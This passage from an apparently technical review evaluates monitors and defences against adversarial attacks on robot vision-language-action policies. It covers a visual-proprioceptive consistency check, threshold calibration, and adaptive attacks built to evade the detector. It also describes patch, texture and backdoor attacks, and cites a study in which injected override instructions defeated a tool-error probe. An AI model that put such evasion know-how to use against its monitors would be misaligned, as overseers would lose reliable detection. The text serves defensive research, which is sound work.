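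Results in the appendix to *TMT* suggest that detectors struggle with GoBA because clean episodes of tasks missing from their training data also look strange to them. After the five detectors had trained on clean episodes of every task, their AUROCs on GoBA rose to between 0.73 and 0.99, with four above 0.97. *TMT* suggests that GoBA's movements may be hard to detect because they look purposeful and ordinary, but they were just as purposeful when detection improved. A builder whose robot performs a fixed list of tasks should therefore collect clean runs of all of them before buying or designing anything more elaborate.

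How well probes detect PGD-10 is still unknown. Trinh and colleagues tested only scores based on the policy's outputs, and they list probes on intermediate activations as one direction they left unexplored. Probes may work, since an altered image can only change the action by changing the activations. But clean activations also vary with the task, the lighting and the position of the arm, and a probe would have to distinguish the attack's effect from this variation.

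Evidence from language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools, is a reason for caution. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes on normal runs to spot wrong tool calls, then tested them under three kinds of attack. They compared the probes with simple measures of uncertainty, such as entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words. The worst case was a model with 14 billion parameters, given instructions meant to override its own. The probe's AUROC was 0.431, which means it ranked correct calls as more suspicious than wrong ones more often than not, while the AUROC of entropy was 0.758.

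That collapse occurred in one of nine combinations of model and attack. Under the other two attacks, the same model's probe did about as well as without an attack (0.702 and 0.731, against 0.695). On a smaller model, the probe was already far behind entropy on normal runs (0.621 against 0.799), so attacks don't explain all of the probes' poor results. When a probe is trained only on clean data, its results on clean data don't show whether it will keep working under attack or fail badly.

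Robot builders can't simply switch to entropy, though. *SAFE* reports that the average entropy of the action tokens was close to chance at predicting ordinary failures, even without an attack, with an AUROC of 0.48 on familiar tasks and 0.54 on new ones.

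## Checking the image against the robot's joint sensors

The scores in the previous section all come from the policy itself, so an altered image can distort the score along with the action. Joint sensors don't have this weakness, because a printed patch cannot falsify their readings. Wang, Xu and Li's detector uses the joint readings to calculate where the arm should appear in the camera image, estimates where it seems to be from the vision encoder's features, and raises an alarm when the two positions are far apart. They call this visual-proprioceptive consistency. *ActFovea*, a broader safeguard by Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), also predicts the gripper's place in the image from joint readings.

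The method needs clean recordings, a 3D model of the robot and a calibrated camera. It does not change the policy's weights or need examples of attacks.

### Why patches disturb the robot's view of itself

The check can only catch attacks that make the encoder misplace the arm, so its value depends on how many attacks do this. To find out, Wang, Xu and Li compared the encoder's features before and after adding a patch. They first used the patch by Wang, Han and colleagues that pushes the movement numbers far from their correct values. The features changed mostly where the patch was, and there they became strongly robot-like, as if a second arm had entered the scene. The patch from *VLA-Hijack* by Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), which is designed to suppress the real arm's features, changed features across the whole image. With both patches, the features no longer show the arm where it really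 is.

Fu, Jiang and colleagues argue that every VLA policy has to find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement. As evidence, they pasted a plain, unoptimised picture of a robot arm into the scene. OpenVLA's failure rate on the Spatial suite rose from 16.0% to 66.2%, compared with 26.8% for a patch of random noise. The picture had little effect on other policies. On the same suite, UniVLA's failure rate rose from 2.4% to 4.8% and CronusVLA's from 7.4% to 8.2%. OpenVLA therefore relies strongly on the arm's appearance, but not all policies do. π0 seems to rely on it to some extent, since adding an arm cut its success on Spatial from 95% to 59% in tests by Wang, Xu and Li.

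### Where the arm should appear

The first step uses the manufacturer's 3D model of the wrist, palm and gripper. The builder samples points on the surfaces of these parts once, in advance. At every time step $t$, the program then calculates the pixel at which each point $p_n$ should appear:

$$u_n = \Pi\big(K,\; T_{\text{base}\to\text{camera}}\; T_{\text{part}\to\text{base}}(q_t)\; p_n\big)$$

Here $q_t$ is the set of joint readings. The transformation $T_{\text{part}\to\text{base}}$ uses forward kinematics to turn these readings into a position relative to the robot's base. $T_{\text{base}\to\text{camera}}$ describes how the camera is mounted, $K$ holds the lens parameters, and $\Pi$ is perspective projection.

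The encoder's list of numbers for one small square of the image is called a token. If at least one projected point falls inside square $k$, the program sets $m_{t,k}=1$, meaning the robot should be visible there. Otherwise it sets $m_{t,k}=0$. The sampled parts don't include the forearm or upper arm, so these mostly count as background where they are visible.

### Where the encoder sees it

The second step needs a model of what robot tokens normally look like. Wang, Xu and Li ran the encoder on 1,000 clean training frames per suite, spread evenly over the ten tasks, and used the expected positions to sort the tokens into robot and background. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to each group, which means calculating its mean and covariance. For a new token $z_{t,k}$, the program calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance to each group, using the same measure that the action-anomaly score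 applies to commands. The token's robot-likeness is its distance to the background group, $\mathcal{D}_B$, minus its distance to the robot group, $\mathcal{D}_R$:

$$\mathcal{R}_{t,k} = \mathcal{D}_B(z_{t,k}) - \mathcal{D}_R(z_{t,k})$$

A token 40 away from the background group and 10 away from the robot group has a robot-likeness of 40 − 10 = 30. The subtraction matters because features from an encoder's deeper layers can look similar across the image, so distance to the robot group alone may not pick out the arm.

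A softmax then converts the robot-likeness values into weights that add up to one:

$$\pi_{t,k} = \frac{\exp(\mathcal{R}_{t,k}/T)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathcal{R}_{t,j}/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the most robot-like tokens. The result is a map of where the arm seems to be according to the encoder. The detector's score measures how far this map strays from the expected region:

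$$D_{PV} = \sqrt{\sum_k \pi_{t,k}\; \min_{j:\,m_{t,j}=1} \lVert p_k - p_j\rVert^2}$$

In this formula, $p_k$ is the centre of square $k$. For each square, the program finds the distance to the nearest square where the robot should be, squares that distance, and multiplies the result by the square's weight. The score is the square root of the sum. If 90% of the weight lies in the expected region and 10% on a patch ten squares away, the score is √(0.1 × 10²), or about 3.2 squares. If half the weight is on the patch, the score rises to about 7.1.

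The score can also catch an attack that erases the arm's features. The weights always add up to one, so any weight the arm loses moves to the rest of the image, most of which is far from the arm.

The formula could also miss a patch stuck to the gripper. Every square in the expected region has a distance of zero, so the patch would add nothing to the score, however robot-like it looked. Wang, Xu and Li moved patches over 50 positions and found that patches near the arm were only slightly harder to detect. At one to three squares away, the AUROC was still at least 0.923 on OpenVLA and 0.902 on π0. Those results do not cover patches on the gripper itself, which need testing because Yan and colleagues found that a patch on the arm made the policy fail in every episode.

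### Finding the patch and hiding it

After an alarm, the defence looks for the tokens that caused it. Because the score is differentiable, the program can use its gradient to calculate how strongly each pixel influences it. A single gradient is noisy, so the program averages the gradients over 16 copies of the image with random noise added, a technique called SmoothGrad. The averaged influence is high at the real arm as well as at the patch, so the program excludes the region where the arm should be and ranks the remaining tokens by their influence.

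It then masks tokens one at a time, starting with the top-ranked, and recalculates the score after each one until the score falls below the threshold or a fixed budget runs out. The masking takes place inside the encoder's attention layers and leaves the pixels unchanged. Adding minus infinity to a token's attention value before the softmax gives it a weight of zero, so the other tokens receive no information from it.

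Wang, Xu and Li describe the defence as lightweight, and on clean frames it adds little computation beyond the distance calculations. An alarm requires more, with 16 gradient calculations and another pass through the encoder for every token masked. The procedure also has no safe stop. If it reaches its limit while the score is still too high, the policy acts on the image anyway.

### Comparison with detectors that use only the image

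Wang, Xu and Li compared their score with five older methods that do not use joint readings. Deep kNN measures how far an image's features are from the nearest clean examples. Feature Squeezing applies simple transformations to the image and checks whether the model's output changes. ARMOR looks for places that receive an abnormal amount of attention in the encoder. LGS looks for sharp changes between neighbouring pixels and smooths them.

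The fifth method, Jedi, was designed to repair images. It marks regions of high entropy, where pixel values are hard to predict, uses a small neural network to complete their outline, and fills them in from the surroundings. *SpaNN* (2025), a study of patch detection, turns Jedi into a detector by running the model on both the original and the repaired image and raising an alarm if the predictions differ. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), Jedi detected 90% of patches on average in its original evaluation, which did not involve robots.

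For each suite and attack, the comparison used 280 clean and 280 attacked frames, seven from each of 40 episodes. Frames from the same episode resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than 280 independent frames would. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the four suites. Where there were several patches, it gives the lowest and highest averages.

| Detector | OpenVLA, seven patches | OpenVLA, added arm | π0, three patches | π0, added arm |
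|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep kNN | 0.942–0.994 | 0.781 | 0.998–1.000 | 0.713 |
| Feature Squeezing | 0.903–0.932 | 0.533 | 0.566–0.995 | 0.621 |
| ARMOR | 0.829–0.959 | 0.509 | 0.439–0.921 | 0.477 |
| Jedi | 0.929–0.984 | 0.501 | 0.931–0.985 | 0.497 |
| LGS | 0.379–0.931 | 0.502 | 0.765–1.000 | 0.543 |
| Visual-proprioceptive consistency | 0.990–0.999 | 0.974 | 0.986–0.998 | 0.950 |

On ordinary patches, the advantage over Deep kNN is small. Deep kNN's average AUROC on OpenVLA never falls below 0.942, although the paper describes it as dropping substantially there, and on π0 it does slightly better than the new score on all three patches. Its performance is uneven, however. For the patch that forces a chosen command on OpenVLA, its AUROC falls to 0.789 on the hardest suite, while the new score's lowest value is 0.995. A builder without a calibrated camera could still use Deep kNN to detect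 conspicuous patches.

LGS does worse than chance on three of the OpenVLA patches. Wang, Xu and Li note that patches made for OpenVLA look smoother than those made for π0, and a method that detects sharp edges would miss them. Some of the baseline figures may contain a copying error, because for both Jedi and LGS, the results for two OpenVLA patches are identical to three decimal places, in the average and in the worst suite.

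The methods differ most clearly on the added arm. It looks natural, so image-only detectors have little to find, and on OpenVLA they fall to between 0.50 and 0.78. The test also suits the new score unusually well, because the score measures robot-like objects outside the expected region. A harmless second robot at the same workbench would therefore probably set off the alarm. That alarm would be partly justified, since the added arm reduced OpenVLA's success on Spatial from 78% to 6%.

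Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence in *DMT-Attack* that natural-looking attacks evade image-only detectors. They used an image generator to search for ordinary-looking textures, such as tablecloth patterns, that make a policy fail. The textures disrupted 57.9% of the episodes that the policies otherwise completed. A feature detector calibrated on clean scenes flagged 45% of the textures, compared with 97.5–100% of optimised patches. It is unknown how well the joint-sensor check would work against these textures. The search rewarded failed tasks and changes in attention and movement, but not robot-like features, so the textures may or may not shift the arm's apparent position.

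The new score still separated clean frames from attacked ones well when the lighting and background changed. Wang, Xu and Li tested it on altered LIBERO scenes without refitting the Gaussians, and the AUROC stayed at 0.905 or higher for every attack and suite. However, AUROC measures only how well the score ranks attacked frames against clean ones. If new lighting raised the scores of clean and attacked frames together, the AUROC would stay high, but a threshold chosen under the old lighting would produce false alarms.

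### Success with the defence switched on

The closed-loop tests used a threshold set from clean images with random-noise patches added, without any attack data. Wang, Xu and Li ran 100 episodes per suite for each attack, so each average below covers 400 episodes. The patches by Wang, Han and colleagues rely on OpenVLA's discrete movement values, so they have no π0 result.

| Attack | OpenVLA, undefended → defended | π0, undefended → defended |
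|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% → 68.0% | 92.0% → 91.8% |
| Patch by Fu, Jiang and colleagues | 2.0% → 62.3% | 21.3% → 89.3% |
| Patch by Lu and colleagues | 0% → 63.0% | 76.3% → 91.5% |
| Patch by Xu and colleagues | 0.3% → 62.0% | 81.5% → 92.3% |
| Four patches by Wang, Han and colleagues | 0–4.8% → 60.5–64.5% | – |
| Added arm | 4.0% → 60.3% | 45.3% → 83.0% |

On OpenVLA, the defence restored between 88% and 95% of the success that each attack had taken away, without measurably lowering success on clean images. Recovery was least reliable on the Long suite, where defended success ranged from 40% to 51% depending on the attack, compared with 53% for the undefended policy on clean images. On π0, two of the three patches were weak even without the defence, so the informative tests are the third patch, by Fu, Jiang and colleagues, and the added arm. The added arm left the largest gap, with defended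 success about nine percentage points below the clean level.

These are large gains for a defence that requires no retraining. However, the closed-loop comparison only covers the robot with and without this defence. It doesn't report how many tasks the robot would complete with ARMOR, Jedi or LGS, which can also remove or suppress a suspicious region. The results therefore show that finding and masking the patch works, but not how much of the recovery depends on the joint sensors.

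*RECLAIM*, the defence by Zhu and colleagues, gives a rough idea of that contribution. It searches for patches where the policy's attention is concentrated, and uses joint readings to discount attention on the robot's own arm. Against the patch that maximises movement errors, it raised OpenVLA's success from 0% to 52.9% over 240 episodes. Without the discount, success was 50.4%. The difference was larger on the Goal suite, 65.0% against 53.3%, but with 60 episodes in each condition it could be due to chance. Joint readings may matter more in the method of Wang, Xu and Li, which uses them to raise the alarm, whereas *RECLAIM* uses them mainly to narrow its search.

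Wang, Xu and Li also tested their defence on a real WidowX arm running OpenVLA, which had to pick up a yellow toy duck and place it in a blue bowl. The robot succeeded in 19 of 20 clean trials and in 5 of 20 with a patch designed to misdirect the hand. With the defence on, the detector caught the attack in all 20 trials and the robot completed the task in 16. The improvement from 5 to 16 is too large to plausibly be chance, but the remaining gap to 19 could be. They tested only one task and one type of patch, and they give no false-alarm rate for clean runs on the real arm.

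### Two attempts to evade the check

Wang, Xu and Li designed two adaptive attacks, both based on the patch that maximises the error in OpenVLA's movements. In the first, the attacker tries to cause errors while leaving the features of the real arm unchanged. To do this, the attacker adds a penalty equal to the average relative change in the features of the robot's tokens, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. The patch remained effective when $\lambda$ was small, but it distorted the arm's features. A large $\lambda$ preserved those features, but the patch then did little more harm than random noise.

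The second attack targets the detector's score directly. The attacker looks for the patch $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\;\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - a^{\text{adv}}\rVert^2 \;-\; \lambda\, D_{PV}$$

where $a$ is the correct action and $a^{\text{adv}}$ the action under attack. The paper prints a plus sign between the two terms, but this would reward the attacker for being caught, so it is presumably a slip in notation. The outcome resembled that of the first test. Patches with a small $\lambda$ worked but did not evade detection, and patches with a large $\lambda$ became harder to detect but ended up about as harmless as noise.

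This is better evidence than most detectors in this field have, since the second attacker knows exactly how the score works. It supports the design only in part, because both tests cover one policy (not π0), one suite (Spatial) and one attack family. The researchers' own analysis showed that this patch works by creating a phantom second arm, so a penalty on phantom arms removes the patch's main way of causing harm. An attack that disguises the target object might lose much less of its effectiveness under the same penalty.

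The first test is also meant to show that attacks succeed because they distort the robot's features, but it doesn't fully establish this, since almost any strong constraint weakens an attack. A useful control would preserve the features of the target object, or of an equally large piece of background, with the same penalty weight. If the attack still succeeded under that constraint but not under the original one, the explanation would be much more convincing.

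Neither attack targeted the masking step. The defence exempts only the arm's expected region from masking, so an attacker could let the alarm trigger and design a patch that makes the defence mask the object the robot needs to see. Whether such a patch is feasible is an open question.

### What the check takes for granted

The defence assumes that the joint readings have not been tampered with. An intruder in the robot's control network might be able to alter them to match a phantom arm. Researchers have hardly studied this kind of attack. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists 58 records of attacks, only four of which directly target the robot's information about its own state and its surroundings. It calls for more work on whether sensor data and the robot's recorded state agree.

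The check can also miss an attack when the joint readings are accurate. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), another survey, describes a backdoor called State Backdoor, in which particular starting positions of the joints trigger the harmful behaviour. The camera shows the arm in its true position, so the image matches the joint readings and the check finds no mismatch.

The second assumption is that the camera calibration is valid. When Wang, Xu and Li rotated the camera by three degrees without updating the calibration, their score distinguished the rotated views from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.849 on OpenVLA and 0.875 on π0. At five degrees, both were about 0.95. They present this as another use for the method, since a knocked camera can also make a policy fail. But after a knock, part of the real gripper lies outside its predicted region, so the automatic defence may treat the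 gripper as the intruder and mask it. A builder would need a separate calibration check before letting every alarm trigger masking.

### Attacks that leave the arm alone

Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge that an attack could change how the policy perceives an object without affecting how it perceives the robot. Their check might miss such an attack. They expect these attacks to require detailed knowledge of the task and therefore transfer poorly to other tasks.

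Two studies of repainted objects make this less reassuring. In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) optimised the surface colours of the object that the robot handles. π0's average failure rate across the four suites rose from 4.6% to 71.8%, although each texture was made for a single task. With 3D-printed objects and a real arm, the failure rate was about 67%. Simple image clean-up, such as JPEG compression, blurring or reducing the number of colours, made almost no difference in simulation.

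Dai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *UniTexture*, repainted one plate or bowl and used it unchanged in all ten tasks of a suite, so they didn't need a separate texture for each task. Average success over two policies and two suites fell from 90.0% to 48.4%. When a texture was reused on the other suite, OpenVLA's success was 24–72%, compared with 80–84% on clean images. Textures made for π0.5 reduced OpenVLA's success to 26–61%, but textures made for OpenVLA left π0.5 at 92–97%. The attack needs gradients from a policy and an object that appears in every task, as the plate and bowl do in both suites.

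π0.5 also receives the robot's joint readings as an input. Those readings stayed correct throughout, yet the repainted plate cut its success on Spatial from 99% to 33%. Giving a policy honest joint readings therefore does not protect it from a misleading image.

Nobody has tested the joint-sensor check on these textures. It would detect them if they happened to create robot-like features elsewhere in the image or weaken the arm's features. Even then, the score would change least during grasping, because the object is next to the gripper and any robot-like features on it are only a square or two from the expected region.

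Wang, Xu and Li tested only patches and the added arm, so the defence is also untested against whole-image attacks such as PGD-10. PGD-10 can alter every token, which might scatter the robot-like weight across the image and produce a high score. It might also change the action while leaving the arm's apparent position correct. Masking is unlikely to restore success in either case, since it relies on most of the image being unaltered. The results for this defence therefore cannot be compared with those of Trinh and colleagues, who tested their monitors on PGD-10 rather than patches.

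## Setting the alarm threshold

The alarm threshold determines how often the robot stops or otherwise reacts when nothing is wrong. A badly chosen threshold can make a useful score look worthless or a weak score look good.

The standard procedure needs only clean episodes, divided into separate sets. The builder fits the score on one set, for example by computing the average command and its normal variation, and chooses the threshold on another. Reusing the first set would make the threshold too low and cause too many false alarms on new clean episodes, because a fitted average lies closer to the data it came from than to new data. The builder decides on an acceptable false-positive rate, sets the threshold at the matching quantile of the clean scores (the 92nd percentile for a rate of 8%) and keeps it fixed. The builder then measures the actual false-positive rate on clean episodes from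 other random seeds, and checks whether it holds in clean runs with new lighting, a moved camera or unfamiliar tasks.

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) presents a detector for ordinary task failures. It makes small random changes to the policy's weights and measures how much the resulting actions disagree. For each LIBERO suite, Lee and Har reserved 50 successful clean episodes, five per task, for setting thresholds and fitted the competing detectors on 50 others.

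### Frames, steps and episodes

A false-positive rate of 1% can describe an excellent detector or a useless one, depending on whether it counts frames, steps or episodes. If the robot stops at the first alarm, an episode of 300 steps contains 300 chances of a false one. With a false-positive rate of $p$ per step, and steps that are independent of each other, the rate per episode is

$$1-(1-p)^{300}$$

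Over a 300-step episode, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step gives about 26% per episode, and 1% per step gives about 95%. An episode rate of 8% requires a per-step rate of $p = 1-0.92^{1/300}$, or about 0.028%, which is one false alarm in roughly 3,600 steps.

Scores at successive steps are correlated because successive camera images are nearly identical, so one high score on a clean image tends to be followed by several more. Many detectors strengthen this correlation by smoothing the scores. Lee and Har, for example, average the last five. If a score changed only once every ten steps, a 300-step episode would contain 30 independent chances of a false alarm instead of 300, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step would give 3% per episode instead of 26%. Depending on how the alarms cluster, the same step rate can produce any episode rate from 0.1% to 30%.

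Calibrating on the highest score in each episode avoids the problem. For clean episode $i$ with scores $s_{i,t}$, the builder records

$$M_i = \max_t \, s_{i,t}$$

The monitor raises an alarm in episode $i$ exactly when the episode's maximum score $M_i$ exceeds the threshold. The false-positive rate per episode is therefore the share of clean episodes whose maximum exceeds the threshold, however strongly the steps depend on each other. The drawback is a smaller sample, since 50 episodes of 300 steps give 50 data points instead of 15,000.

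Builders also have to decide which episodes to count when measuring false positives. *SAFE* defines a false positive as a flag at any time during a successful episode, which leaves out clean episodes that fail. That definition suits a failure detector, but an attack detector should be measured on every clean episode, because an alarm without an attack is false even if the robot then drops the object. On the Long suite, DeepThinkVLA fails about 19% of episodes without any attack, so *SAFE*'s definition would leave out about 19% of the clean episodes.

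How low the rate should be depends on how rare attacks are. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, use Bayes' rule to work out what share of a failure detector's alarms are real. For attacks the formula becomes

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

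where $\pi$ is the share of episodes under attack and TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of attacked episodes that raise an alarm. Suppose one episode in a thousand is attacked and the detector catches 90% of attacks. With a false-positive rate of 8% per episode, only about 1% of alarms are real. With a rate of 0.1%, about 47% are. An 8% target is therefore convenient for comparing detectors in a simulator, but a warehouse that calls a person at every alarm would need a far lower one.

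### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration corrects the plain quantile for the small number of clean episodes. With $n$ calibration episodes and a target rate $\alpha$, the builder sorts the maximum scores and takes the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. For 50 clean episodes and a target of 8%, 51 × 0.92 is 46.92, so the threshold is the 47th smallest score. A new episode raises an alarm if its maximum is higher than that.

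This works because a new clean episode from the same conditions as the 50 calibration episodes is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. Its score exceeds the 47th smallest calibration score in four of those places, so the chance of a false alarm is 4/51, or 7.8%. The uncorrected 92nd percentile would be the 46th smallest score, and the chance would be 5/51, or 9.8%, which misses the target. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector that tracks the objects in a scene, uses the uncorrected quantile and so treats its error level as approximate.

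The argument relies on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new episodes together would leave their joint probabilities unchanged. This holds for independent runs of the same tasks with the same robot, camera and lighting, but fails if the new episode takes place in a brighter room. The argument also covers only false alarms, so a threshold can meet its target false-alarm rate and still miss every attack.

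Small samples limit how low the target can be. If $k$ is larger than $n$, no calibration score is high enough, and the formula sets the threshold to infinity, which switches the alarm off. A target of 8% needs at least 12 clean episodes, and 0.1% needs 999. Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 successful calibration episodes per real-robot run, so they could not set a threshold for any target below about 7%. Lee and Har had 20 on their real arm and a target of 5%. The formula then selects the highest score, so a single odd episode could have decided the threshold.

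Even with 50 episodes, the 7.8% is an average over many possible calibration sets. A builder has only one set, and its threshold may have a true false-alarm rate well above or below that average. For independent episodes, the standard formula for ranked samples gives a 90% chance that the true rate is between about 3% and 15%, and a 43% chance that it exceeds 8%. Using the 49th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 47th reduces the latter chance to about 8%, but the higher threshold will also miss more attacks. Checking the threshold also takes many episodes, since four alarms in 50 held-out clean episodes, a measured rate of 8%, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 19%.

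Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated with the maximum-score rule in 14 runs on LIBERO-X, a harder variant of LIBERO, with targets from 10% to 50%. On tasks that the calibration data covered, the realised rate met the target in 57–71% of runs. This is about what one should expect, because a method designed to achieve the right rate on average will overshoot in a large minority of runs. Podolinsky and colleagues nevertheless warn that such thresholds can give a false sense of safety.

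Their more demanding alternative, Learn-then-Test, accepts a threshold only if, with 90% confidence, it keeps false alarms below a set limit and catches at least a chosen share of failures before they happen. If no threshold qualifies, the procedure returns none. On familiar tasks, both conditions held in every run that returned a threshold, but for targets of 15% and above, 4 to 7 of the 14 runs returned none. The perfect record therefore comes from the easier runs. The guarantee on caught failures also requires examples of failures. An attack detector would need attacked episodes instead, and the guarantee would cover only similar attacks.

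### One threshold for the whole episode, or one that moves

A constant threshold must be higher than the scores in the noisiest part of a normal episode. If the score always jumps when the gripper closes, the threshold must be above that jump, and an attack during the approach, when the score is normally low, may go undetected. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls the constant threshold simple but conservative for this kind of reason and also describes a threshold that varies over time.

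*SAFE* uses such a moving threshold, as does *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), another failure detector. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* computes the average score at each step from 30% of the calibration episodes. It uses the remaining 70% to measure the furthest a normal episode's score rises above that average, and this distance sets the height of the threshold. The threshold still limits false alarms per episode because it is based on the largest deviation in each one.

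A moving threshold relies on step 80 of one episode resembling step 80 of another. Lee and Har chose a constant threshold because changed scenes can alter the robot's speed, and Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) did so in *VLA-FAIL* because some of their real tasks varied greatly in length. Attacks are another reason to keep the threshold constant. An attack that slows or stalls the arm also shifts the episode's timing, so a detector with a moving threshold might compare the score during a grasp with the threshold meant for a later phase.

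### Three published rules

The published defences against image attacks set their thresholds in different ways. Trinh and colleagues set the threshold for their fused monitor on the clean episodes of two random seeds and test it on the episodes of a third, rotating until each seed has served as the test. Wang, Xu and Li calibrate their joint-sensor check on single frames. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which covers parts of the image in turn and checks that the actions agree, applies the conformal rule to the worst disagreement in each clean episode.

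| | Trinh and colleagues | Wang, Xu and Li | Lu, Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | episode | frame | episode |
| Calibration data | clean episodes from the other two seeds | clean training images with random-noise patches | clean episodes not used to fit the score |
| Permitted false alarms | 8% | below 5% | 50% |
| After an alarm | the episode counts as a failure | the robot masks part of the image and continues | the robot acts without a certificate |

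The leave-one-seed-out rule is the easiest to interpret because it counts false alarms by episode, and each alarm stops one episode. The realised false-alarm rates ranged from 3.5% to 9.5%, depending on the weight given to each score. An average over suites can hide large differences between them. With the text score alone, the monitor flagged 3.7% of clean episodes overall. It stopped no episode on Object that would have succeeded, but on Spatial it stopped enough to lower clean success by 8.7 percentage points. The rule also provides little evidence of how a threshold would perform under new conditions, since all three seeds share the same tasks, camera and lighting.

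Wang, Xu and Li added random-noise patches to the clean images they used to set the threshold, so that not every harmless sticker would raise an alarm. These images are harder than ordinary clean ones, which made the threshold stricter than its 5% false-alarm target suggests. On clean frames without patches, the false-alarm rate averaged 1.7% on OpenVLA and 0.9% on π0, and did not exceed 3.0% on any suite. At the same thresholds, the check caught 97.8% of attacked frames on OpenVLA and 93.8% on π0. Detection was lowest on the Long suite, at about 92% for both policies.

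These rates are per frame, so they are not directly comparable to the 8% of Trinh and colleagues, although they are much lower. Over 300 independent frames, a rate of 1.7% would cause at least one false alarm in more than 99% of clean episodes. The true share is probably smaller because frames are correlated. False alarms do little harm in this defence, since masking a few squares of a clean image did not measurably lower success. Anyone who made the robot stop at each alarm instead would have to recalibrate the threshold per episode.

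*CertVLA* sets $\alpha = 0.5$, well above the other two values. The threshold therefore sits at about the median clean score, and the defence may reject up to half of all clean episodes. That rate would be worrying for a monitor that stops the robot, but here rejection means that at least one action in the episode lacks a mathematical guarantee. The robot still performs its best available action and often completes the task. Lu, Peng and colleagues accept many rejections because a tighter threshold strengthens the guarantee by requiring the certified action to lie closer to one computed with the attack covered up. Lowering $\alpha$ would certify more episodes, with a weaker guarantee for each.

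### A threshold that made a monitor look 24.6 points better

Trinh and colleagues also describe how a poor threshold spoiled a comparison. The comparison began with a sweep of thresholds for the plan–action consistency score, where a low value is suspicious.

| Alarm if agreement is below | Attacks detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 0% |
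| 0.8 | 100% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 95% |

With a threshold of 0.7, the text-only monitor stopped between 40% and 67% of clean episodes in full rollouts, five to eight times the 8% target. That threshold had seemed the obvious choice because it had earlier given perfect detection with no false alarms.

They then compared this monitor with a fused one that gave equal weight to the text score and the action-anomaly score. Defended success was 24.6 percentage points higher with the fused monitor, but only because the text-only monitor stopped so many episodes, each of which counted as a failure. With both thresholds calibrated to the same 8% target, the text-only monitor did better. Under PGD-10, defended success was 48.8% with the text score alone and 42.2% with the fused monitor. If the fused monitor also achieved 42.2% in the faulty comparison, the text-only monitor must have achieved only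 about 17.6%, although the policy succeeded in 49.8% of episodes with no monitor.

Trinh and colleagues attribute the 24.6 points to miscalibration and exclude them from their main results. Miscalibration explains why the comparison was unfair, but not how a threshold with no false positives in one test stopped about half of the clean episodes in another.

The most likely cause is that the consistency checker averages its score over an episode, whereas the monitor checks each step and stops the episode at the first flag. Clean episode averages were around 0.867 with a standard deviation of 0.025, so an average below 0.7 would be extremely unlikely. A single plan can fall that low much more easily. If it names the right object in a proper sentence but gets no credit for direction or gripper, it scores 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. If an episode has 300 independent steps, one such plan in every 270 to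 590 would be enough to stop 40–67% of clean episodes.

The choice of episodes may also have contributed. The standard deviation of 0.025 comes from 200 episodes, 150 from the Object suite and 50 from Spatial. For a broader set of 300 episodes from all four suites, the published confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.09, more than three times as large. But if the episode averages in that set were normally distributed, only about 3% would fall below 0.7, so the narrow choice of episodes probably cannot explain the whole discrepancy. If applying the 0.7 threshold to episode averages in the same rollouts eliminated the false alarms, that would show that the unit caused them.

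Running the score live does not by itself cause so many false alarms. In a separate live test of the consistency score, Trinh and colleagues report a clean false-positive rate of 6.3%, but they do not state its unit.

### Changes that make a threshold wrong

A threshold can become wrong even when the score still works. Wang, Xu and Li's score kept its high AUROC under new lighting and backgrounds, but they don't report the old threshold's false-positive rate in those conditions. Lee and Har's results show why that rate is needed. They applied their thresholds from ordinary LIBERO scenes unchanged to altered ones and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged.

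On Spatial scenes with a changed environment, a detector based on distance from familiar activations had the highest AUROC of the five detectors, 0.948, but a balanced accuracy of only 0.682. Lee and Har's own score had a lower AUROC, 0.823, and a higher balanced accuracy, 0.727. The activation-based detector ranked episodes better but classified them less accurately because its threshold no longer fitted the scores. The failures here were ordinary ones, with no attacker, but the same mismatch can affect any score with a fixed threshold.

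Camera movement can cause many more false alarms. On the Spatial suite with OpenVLA, Wang, Xu and Li's threshold falsely flagged 2.8% of clean frames. If the scores for normal and turned views followed bell curves of equal width, the AUROCs for separating them, 0.849 at three degrees and 0.948 at five, would imply that the false alarm rate rises to about a third of frames and then to about two thirds. The exact rates depend on that assumption, but a slightly knocked camera could clearly make a detector that rarely raises false alarms raise them often.

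New tasks break exchangeability most directly. When Podolinsky and colleagues applied maximum-score thresholds to tasks missing from the calibration data, the false-positive rate met its target in at most 21% of runs. Learn-then-Test thresholds did better, meeting the target in 40–86% of the runs where the procedure returned one, but the guarantee no longer held. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* acknowledges that exchangeability holds only approximately for new tasks, and describes calibrating on known tasks as standard practice. A builder who knows the new task in advance can do better by recording clean runs of it for calibration. Retraining the policy also requires new runs, because it changes the actions and activations that many of the scores measure.

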